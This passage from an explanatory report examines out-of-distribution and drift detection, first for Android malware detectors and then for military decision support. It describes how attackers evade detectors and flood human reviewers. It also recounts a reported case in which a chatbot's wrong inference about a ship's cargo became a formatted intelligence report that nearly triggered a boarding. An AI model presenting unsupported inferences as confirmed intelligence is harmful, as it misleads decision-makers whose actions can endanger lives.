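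The variety of normal traffic is still a problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *CADE* that an intrusion detector trained only on normal traffic may catch new attacks but can easily fail when normal traffic changes. Comparing how often combinations of features occur in two sets of traffic has a similar limit, because it shows which combinations have become more common but not whether they indicate an attack.

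### Transcendent and the quarantine of doubtful predictions

Transcendent withholds a classifier's answer when an app fits poorly with past apps of the same class. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed it from an earlier system called Transcend. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Split the labelled apps into a training set for the classifier and a calibration set.
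2. Score each calibration app by how poorly it fits its class. For a linear classifier, the score is higher the closer the app lies to the boundary between harmless and malicious.
3. Classify each new app and score it in the same way.
4. Rank its score among those of the calibration apps in the predicted class to get a conformal p-value.
5. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, withhold the answer and put the app in quarantine.

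An app that the classifier labels harmless goes into quarantine if it is closer to the decision boundary than nearly all the harmless calibration apps. A new kind of malware that is far from the boundary on the harmless side would still pass, because distance from the boundary measures how uncertain the label is more than how unfamiliar the app is.

The software chooses these thresholds by trying random pairs on the calibration data and keeping the pair that gives the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of malware alarms that are right) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier catches). Unlike the conformal thresholds described earlier, these do not fix a false alarm rate.

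Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. Its F1 averaged 44% without rejection and 76% on the apps accepted by Transcendent, their rejection method. A slower version, which splits the data in ten ways and takes a majority vote, raised the average from 48% to 95%. When they applied thresholds to the classifier's own probabilities instead of p-values, F1 on accepted apps averaged 39% and 53%.

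With the simplest version, the classifier would have missed every malicious app in quarantine, so quarantining each of them was useful. But F1 doesn't count harmless apps that the classifier labels correctly, so it doesn't measure how many of them were quarantined unnecessarily.

The test also understates the workload in practice. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, fewer than the estimated 80 that an average company can label, but the collection contained only about 142 apps a day. *DRMD* cites an estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play, and rejecting 15% of those would mean up to 1,500 reviews a day.

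### CADE and the distance from known families

CADE, published in 2021, looks for samples from malware families that a classifier has never seen. It learns its own distance measure:

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each sample into a few numbers, with an added penalty for each pair of samples. If the two are a distance *d* apart, the penalty is d² when they belong to the same family and max(0, m − d)² when they don't. This pulls each family together and pushes different families at least *m* apart.
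2. Find the centre of each family and the median distance of its members from that centre. Also compute the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much those distances vary.
3. For a new sample, compute |distance − median| / MAD for every family and keep the smallest value as the unfamiliarity score.
4. Flag the sample if its score is above 3.5. Analysts first see the flagged samples that lie furthest from their nearest centre.

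Suppose the members of a family typically lie 1 unit from its centre, and a new sample lies 2 units away. Its score for that family is 5 if the MAD is 0.2 but only 2 if the MAD is 0.5, so CADE allows more variation in a loosely grouped family. The formula uses the absolute difference, so a sample exactly at the centre of the tighter family also scores 5, which means that CADE, like a typicality test, can flag an input for being too average.

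CADE explains a flag by searching for a small set of features that bring the sample close to the family's centre when replaced with those of a typical family member. For one Android family, these replacements cut the average distance from 5.4 to 0.07, while replacing randomly chosen features left it at 5.4.

Yang and colleagues withheld each of eight Android malware families from training in turn. CADE detected the withheld family with an average F1 of 96%, compared with 80% for Transcend. On network recordings with three kinds of attack, CADE averaged 96% and Transcend 65%. In a test with a security company, CADE trained on 10 families of Windows malware and reached an F1 of 95% on data with 160 new families.

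In one of the Android tests, many false alarms came from two known families with few training samples. As in the tractor example, this confuses thin coverage with a new source. The tests also included entirely new families. Yang and colleagues did not design CADE mainly for gradual change within a class, which is what a detector faces when its only classes are harmless and malicious.

### Why random splits flatter a detector

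Randomly splitting a collection of apps into training and test sets makes a malware detector look better than it will be in use, because malware authors often release many variants of the same program. If a program has 50 near-identical variants and 80% of the data goes into training, each variant in the test set has about 40 near-copies in the training set. A detector in use when the first variant appeared would have had no near-copies to train on.

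A random split also lets the model learn from later developments, such as permissions that did not exist when the older test apps came out. Because the calibration and test apps come from the same period, the threshold fits the test apps better than it would fit apps released a few months later.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published results, including F1 scores as high as 99%, were inflated because detectors had been trained on apps newer than some of the apps used to test them. It also objected to test sets with an unrealistic share of malware. For example, a detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 of 92% if half the test apps are malicious, but 77% if one in ten is. A fair test therefore uses only training apps older than the test apps and a test set with a realistic share of malware.

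*AndroTruth* (2025) tested two models that identify which family a malware sample belongs to. Both did much worse on later samples than in a random split, even though every family in the test had also occurred in training.

Merging collections from different sources can make drift look easier to detect. The original test of Transcend combined two collections of Android apps. Barbero and colleagues compared the features of training and test malware using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 697 in the merged data and averaged 190 in their own data, which came from one source.

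### Results on apps from 2013 to 2025

Kamol and colleagues collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and trained detectors on the apps from 2013. The table gives F1 for detectors that use features read from an app's files without running the app. The first detector never changed after training, while the other two could retrain on up to 400 newly labelled apps a month.

| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
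|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never updated | 92% | 40% | 36% |
| CADE, with monthly labels | 92% | 52% | 21% |
| A 2023 method by Chen, Ding and Wagner, with monthly labels | 96% | 87% | 71% |

The choice of method mattered more than the labels alone, since CADE scored below a model that nobody had updated. The trees' AUROC for telling malware from harmless apps fell from 0.98 in 2014 to 0.84 in 2018–2025, a much smaller drop than in their F1, so part of the F1 loss may come from a threshold that no longer suits the data.

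Disagreement between models could be a warning of drift. Kamol and colleagues trained three classifiers, one on each app's files, one on its behaviour when run, and one on how its functions call one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the three was 0.77 in 2014 and below 0 in 2024.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested whether flags pick out the classifier's mistakes. It compared 16 scores on Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps from *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), about one in ten of them malicious. The classifiers were first trained on apps from 2021, then retrained every month on 400 newly labelled apps, most of them chosen because their predictions were uncertain. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

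The 400 apps ranked most suspicious each month contained between 17% and 31% of the classifier's mistakes, depending on the score used to rank them, while a random 400 would have contained 12%. If 3,400 apps arrive in a month and the classifier gets 8% of them wrong, it makes 272 mistakes. Reviewing 400 apps at random would catch 32 of those mistakes, while reviewing the 400 ranked highest by the best score would catch about 83 and miss 189.

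CADE's distance score was misleading for the apps it rated most familiar. The classifier got 17% of the most familiar 1% wrong, about twice the typical error rate. Malware that resembles familiar apps would produce this pattern, but the study did not test the cause.

For nine of the 16 scores, withholding answers on suspicious apps lowered F1 on the remaining apps, because it removed correct malware detections faster than mistakes. Transcendent raised F1 by six or seven percentage points, but only to 45% at best. Its gains in 2020 were much larger, perhaps partly because Barbero and colleagues set its thresholds with labelled data and never retrained the classifier. Here the thresholds came from unlabelled past scores, as they would in most deployments.

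Monthly retraining did not stop the decline. Every classifier lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 a month. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 paper, also found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. But on three older collections, F1 fell more slowly, stayed level or rose, so a team should test a detector on recent data from its own source.

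### Following one flag through a security team

Suppose a torch app requests access to the phone's contacts. Torch apps and requests for contacts are both common, but the combination is suspicious because a torch app, unlike a messaging app, has no obvious need for contacts. The classifier labels the app harmless, but the system flags it as unfamiliar.

In triage, the team decides how soon to look at the app and whether to block it in the meantime. The flag alone does not justify calling the app malware. When the flag names the features "torch, contacts", an analyst can check what the app does with the contacts instead of reading all its code.

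Next, the analyst labels the app, perhaps after running it in an isolated environment. The studies above rely mostly on labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Kamol and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four programs flagged it and harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest. A security team can't discard the doubtful cases, so its task is harder than the benchmark. Antivirus verdicts can also change after a program has circulated for a while, so the team should check them again later.

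The labelled app then joins the data for the next update. Retraining on everything takes a lot of computation, and retraining only on new apps could make the model worse at detecting old malware. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a compromise called MADAR, which retrains on a mix of typical past samples and outliers.

The model should not supply these labels itself. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself using its own predictions, over two years. Its performance was steady for most of that time but deteriorated in the last four months, as wrong labels led to further mistakes.

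The team should also label a small random sample each month, because accuracy on the flagged apps says little about accuracy on the rest.

Retraining gives attackers some influence over the model, because some of the programs it trains on are theirs. Correct labels reduce the risk but do not remove it, since attackers still affect which examples the model trains on and how often. The team can limit how much of an update comes from any one source and test the new model on a trusted set of older programs before releasing it. The team should also keep the previous version in case the new one is worse.

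### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A detector tuned to catch inputs that are unfamiliar by chance is not guaranteed to catch an attacker who imitates familiar ones. Conformal thresholds limit only false alarms, and a detection rate measured in tests is an average over the unfamiliar inputs in the test set. Attackers do not choose their inputs at random from that set, so a detector that catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs in tests might catch none of theirs.

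Attackers can also overload the people who review flags. If a team can review 80 apps a day and the system usually flags 60, the team can look at every flag. If an attacker submits another 740 unusual but harmless apps and the system flags them all, the team can look at only one flag in ten. Lowering the false alarm rate on ordinary apps would not help, because the added apps really are unfamiliar.

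Teams can limit the damage by grouping near-identical flags and reviewing one from each group, capping how much each account can submit, and reserving some reviews for flags chosen at random. A sudden rise in flags from a few sources is also worth investigating.

### What a robust detector guarantees, and at what cost

Some malware detectors come with a mathematical guarantee against one kind of change. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro designed MalSets so that adding content to a program can never lower its malware score. If S is the set of strings that describe a program and S′ contains all of S and more, then

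score(S) ≤ score(S′)

MalSets turns each string *s* into a list of numbers φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. For each position *j* in the list, it keeps the largest value among all the program's strings, rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(s). The score is

b + w₁r₁(S) + w₂r₂(S) + …, where every wⱼ ≥ 0

Suppose a program has two strings, with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The largest values in each position are (0.9, 0.4). Adding a string with values (0.3, 0.2) changes nothing, and adding one with (0.3, 0.7) raises the second value to 0.7. Adding a string can't lower either value, and no weight is negative, so the score can't fall.

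The drawback of this guarantee is that evidence that a program is harmless can no longer count in its favour. If access to contacts raises the score, the features of a messaging app cannot bring it back down, even though they explain why the app needs the contacts. The table gives F1 for two designs with and without the guarantee, in tests without an attacker.

| Design | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
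|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 10,000 strings | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets, which accepts any string | 48.1% | 38.4% |

MalSets loses about ten percentage points, much less than the older design, partly because it can use strings that first appeared after training. In simulated attacks on MalSets without the guarantee, the strongest attacker succeeded on 96.5% of the malware the detector had caught. Adding the guarantee reduced this to zero. MalSets also had the highest F1 of the detectors tested when the monthly retraining included the altered malware.

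The guarantee applies only to malware that MalSets would have caught in its original form, and with an F1 of 38.4%, MalSets misses many malicious apps, raises many false alarms, or both. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or rewrite parts of a program. It also covers only the malware score, so a separate unfamiliarity score for the same program could still fall when someone adds content.

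Without an attacker, the best ordinary detector in the comparison had an F1 of 43.6%. A team could run it alongside MalSets and raise an alarm if either one does. The guarantee would still hold for the malware that MalSets catches, and the ordinary detector would catch some of the rest, but the team would have to handle false alarms from both.

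## Use in military and intelligence decisions

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses information for a decision-maker, and may also make predictions or recommend an action. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines such systems at the operational level of war, where commanders have to combine a lot of information quickly and lives depend on the result. The aerial recogniser could be one component of a larger system, supplying the vehicle labels for its map.

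Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use general language models. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) reported that replacing Claude in the Pentagon's systems would take months. Engineers would also have to recalibrate any detector that relied on the old model's probabilities or embeddings. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that the CIA plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, including requests for decision support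 systems and software for combining data from many sources.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are normal in war

Wars are rare and differ from one another, so there is little combat data to train on. CSET warns that this limits what AI can analyse or predict in combat, and that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable because they draw on a richer understanding of the context. Exercises provide more data, but it comes from sensors that are not under fire.

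A threshold set in peacetime may be of little use in war. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the images given to an aerial recogniser before a war, and smoke, damaged vehicles and improvised armour raise this to 60% in the first week. Analysts who receive 10,000 images a day would get 6,000 flags. Engineers could bring the rate back to 5% by recalibrating the detector on the new images. But the detector would then treat smoke as familiar, even if nobody had measured the recogniser's accuracy in smoke.

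Opponents also try to make unusual activity look ordinary. In *Did a Chinese-owned Dredger Spy on U.S. Military Operations in the Philippines?*, Shugart traces the position signals of a ship called An Da Kang 3689. It kept to one corridor until March 2024, then sailed to the coast at Laoag and stayed close to the airport there for over two weeks. In April it headed towards China and nearly stopped about 130 nautical miles from the coast. Around that time it began to broadcast a Panamanian flag and a different call sign. Shugart thinks this was probably an attempt to hide what it was doing. *Silent Shadows* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War, is about tracking disguised Chinese vessels.

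A detector that scores each signal separately would not flag a ship for being registered in Panama, because many ships are. A detector that compares a ship with its own past could flag a new route, a long stay and a change of identity, provided it can link the old and new identities. It would show only that the ship's behaviour had changed, so an analyst would still have to work out why.

### Which problems a flag can address

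CSET groups the limits of decision support systems under scope, data and human-machine interaction. The table lists six of the scope and data limits, with invented examples, and shows what a flag for unfamiliar inputs could contribute.

| Limit | Example | What a flag can do |
|---|---|---|
| Context shift | A drone switches from a daylight camera to a thermal one | Report the change, if it shows in the image or its metadata |
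| Scarce data | Only 4 training images show snow at night | Report the gap, but not fill it |
| Skewed data | Many "launchers" in the training data were really decoys | Nothing, because the next decoy looks familiar |
| Unclear scope | Staff use one chatbot for weather, personnel and target lists | Little, until someone defines normal use |
| Predicting people | A rival government has to respond to a blockade | Report that the situation is new, but not predict the response |
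| Irreducible uncertainty | An enemy may attack from the north or the south | Nothing, if similar situations are common in the data |

Flags are most useful for context shifts. For example, when a drone switches to a thermal camera, the engineers may know to load a model trained on thermal images or send the pictures to a specialist.

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs does not measure irreducible uncertainty, which can remain even when a situation is familiar. Suppose a system has records of 40 similar situations, and the enemy attacked from the north in 20 and from the south in the other 20. The next such situation is familiar, so the detector does not flag it, but the best forecast is still an even chance of either direction. More records would not improve the forecast if the enemy chooses at random to avoid being predictable.

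CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which there are no accurate models and little directly observed data. A model with the correct physics can predict where a shell will land even at a range outside its training data, so a flag about the range may be a false alarm. A forecast of how a general will react can be wrong even when every input resembles the training data, in which case no flag will appear.

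### Familiar inputs can still be unsafe

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how out-of-distribution detectors fit into safety assurance, which means showing with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers first define the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions it has to handle safely, such as winds up to a maximum speed.

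The paper's example is a car's traffic sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain only a few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because its engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A distance score could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it would probably pass the unlearned sign, because pictures of that sign resemble the training data. Engineers can find such failures by measuring accuracy separately for each sign.

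Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat in-distribution inputs as safe and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as unsafe. A system may handle an unknown situation well, but its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, covers only the intended conditions.

Staff can also use a system outside its tested conditions without giving it any unusual inputs. If engineers tested the aerial recogniser for counting vehicles in convoys and staff start using its labels to choose targets, the images stay the same, but a wrong label has far worse consequences. Only a rule about permitted uses can guard against this. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision support system.

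Hodge and colleagues want requirements for detectors to be measurable, with a set false positive rate at a set true positive rate, rather than a phrase like "a robust OOD detector". The requirement for the aerial recogniser might be to flag at least 80% of images of snow at night and at most 5% of ordinary images. The requirement should also name the response, such as an alert to an operator, a safe fallback with reduced performance, or retraining.

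They regard the detector as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the data flow, and the model's speed and outputs. They mention a fault in which a temperature module works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. At noon in a summer desert, the module might report 35, which the system would read as 35°F, or about 2°C. The number is ordinary on either scale, so a range check would pass it. A check on combinations could flag it, because near-freezing temperatures are rare at that time and place.

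### A last line of defence

Heim and Frank (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection: Knowing When AI Doesn't Know*, set out a similar position for the US Department of Defense. They work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that helps the department test AI systems. In one of their scenarios, a surveillance system trained to identify vehicles in the desert mistakes civilian vehicles in snowy mountains for military targets.

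They consider OOD detection "a last line of defense" in a layered approach. Every detector makes assumptions about what is normal and what is not, and engineers can rarely verify these assumptions for every change that might occur in use. Heim and Frank think it likely that no method will always detect an unreliable prediction, which fits the impossibility results described earlier. They ask developers to add three other layers:

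- rigorous testing and evaluation before use
- monitors for failures that are already known
- an analysis of the conditions the model is designed for, and of those in which its reliability is unknown.

The other layers of defence change which inputs reach the detector. Suppose it catches 70% of plainly unfamiliar images and 10% of those that closely resemble the training data. On a test with equal numbers of each, its detection rate is 40%. If operating rules already keep the recogniser out of plainly unfamiliar conditions, only the second kind remains, and the detection rate falls to 10%. A detector used as the last layer should therefore be tested on the inputs that get past the earlier layers.

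Heim and Frank also list constraints that matter more in defence than in most other fields. Labelled data are often limited, which makes it hard to define the edge of the training distribution. Opponents may design inputs to fool both the model and its detector. Front-line devices have little computing power, which favours Mahalanobis distance or an energy score over an ensemble or a large store of embeddings. Hodge and colleagues reject ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout for most safety-critical systems in operation because they regard both as approximations good enough only for verification and for systems with low safety requirements.

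In 2023, the SEI and the Pentagon opened a joint centre that studies calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* stated that there were then no established standards for testing or measuring calibrated trust.

### Tools for evaluators

Test and evaluation engineers are among the intended users of DataEval, the Python toolkit mentioned earlier. Its 10-to-15-minute guide shows them how to train an ordinary autoencoder and a variational one, which compresses each input into a probability distribution instead of a single point. They then compare the two on several kinds of unfamiliar input and inspect the rebuilt images to see where each fails. The guide uses handwritten digits, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would work on data from military sensors.

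DataEval separates structural anomalies, such as sensor noise or a damaged image, from semantic shift (new classes). Evaluators should report detection rates for the two separately because they call for different responses. A technician can clean a dirty lens, but an analyst has to examine a new type of enemy vehicle, which will later need its own label.

Heim and Frank point to another free tool, the SEI's Portend, which adds simulated drift to a model's data so that engineers can find out which measures detect it. For the aerial recogniser, they could add more and more fog to familiar images and record when accuracy starts to fall and when the first alarm sounds. If accuracy falls well before the alarm, the threshold is too high or the score detects fog poorly.

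### The report about a Chinese ship

A 2026 case shows how an AI error can reach a military operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

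*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake happened, based on CNN's four sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

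The published accounts do not show that the input was unfamiliar to the chatbot. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where it was headed. Without knowing the cargo or seeing the manifest, outsiders cannot judge how unusual the query was.

The chatbot may have made the mistake because the input combined public text with classified signals intelligence, which seldom appear together in the data that developers use to train general models. But it could also have made the mistake on familiar material. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a model trained on many texts that link one of them to nuclear weapons might repeat that link. In that case, an unfamiliarity score would probably have been low.

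People caught the error by checking the evidence behind the claim. This works whether or not the input is unfamiliar, because it tests whether the conclusion is supported. Software could do part of this check earlier, for example by requiring a source document for each claim and marking claims that only the chatbot had inferred. An analyst would still have to read the documents, since even a real manifest can be misread.

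Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. If the chatbot had shown a warning with its first answer, the second use of AI, to rewrite the text, could easily have removed it before the report reached the officers. A flag therefore has to stay attached to the claim in every later document. For example, the final report could include the note "A chatbot inferred the type of cargo. No source document confirms it."

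### What official rules require

US rules are stricter for weapons than for software that informs people. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for testing that gives sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also keep its engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from its operator.

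A clock and a position fix are enough to check the limits on time and area. An unfamiliarity detector could help check the other conditions, such as weather or target types that were not in the tests, but the directive leaves the method to the developers. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it would not apply to the chatbot in the ship case, even though the chatbot's answer nearly led to an armed boarding.

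JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The reliability principle requires the ministry to keep reviewing and testing the limits within which a system performs acceptably, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new context. A log of inputs flagged as unfamiliar would be one way to notice that the context has changed.

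The Pentagon also has general principles for AI. Schuler says they require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to exercise appropriate judgment over their use. But CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### Flags under time pressure

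Flags can warn staff of failures that would otherwise often go unnoticed. A recogniser trained on vehicles in the desert will still label vehicles in the snow, even if it does so badly, and a commander looking at a map of the labels cannot tell whether they are reliable. Flags also help staff decide what to check first. Suppose a system labels 20 vehicles, two of the labels are wrong, and there is time to check five. Checking five at random would find 0.5 errors on average. If the five labels with the highest unfamiliarity scores contain 40% of the errors on average, checking those instead would find 0.8.

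Flags can create false assurance. In the same example, an average of 1.2 errors remain among the 15 unchecked labels after staff check five. A commander without a detector might act only on the five checked labels. A commander who has one and assumes that unflagged labels are correct might act on all 20. The detector would then have led the commander to act on more wrong labels, even though it helped staff find more errors.

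Time pressure makes this mistake more likely. CSET warns that stress can affect biases in how people respond to a system's outputs, such as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It adds that organisations may rely on a system because it seems easy to use, especially in extreme situations when they are willing to take more risks. The user studies described earlier tested physicians and online participants, so they are weak evidence of what officers would do with a flag minutes before an operation.

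Vasiliuk (2025) argues in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that managing OOD risk on average neglects rare events with severe consequences, and that the risk depends on how many inputs a model processes and how many of them are outliers. The aerial recogniser's detector misses about 12 unfamiliar images a day. If one miss in 1,000 led to a disaster, the chance of a disaster would be about 1.2% on any one day and 66% over a 90-day campaign.

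Flags are therefore worth having in a command post if staff use them only to add checks. An officer who would need a second source before boarding a ship should still need one when the system raises no flag. Units can practise this in exercises by including some wrong labels that carry no flag and recording how many the staff catch. These exercises could be part of the operator training, qualification and regular recertification that CSET proposes. CSET also proposes that units document incidents, and those records would give engineers examples of the unfamiliar inputs that peacetime data lack.
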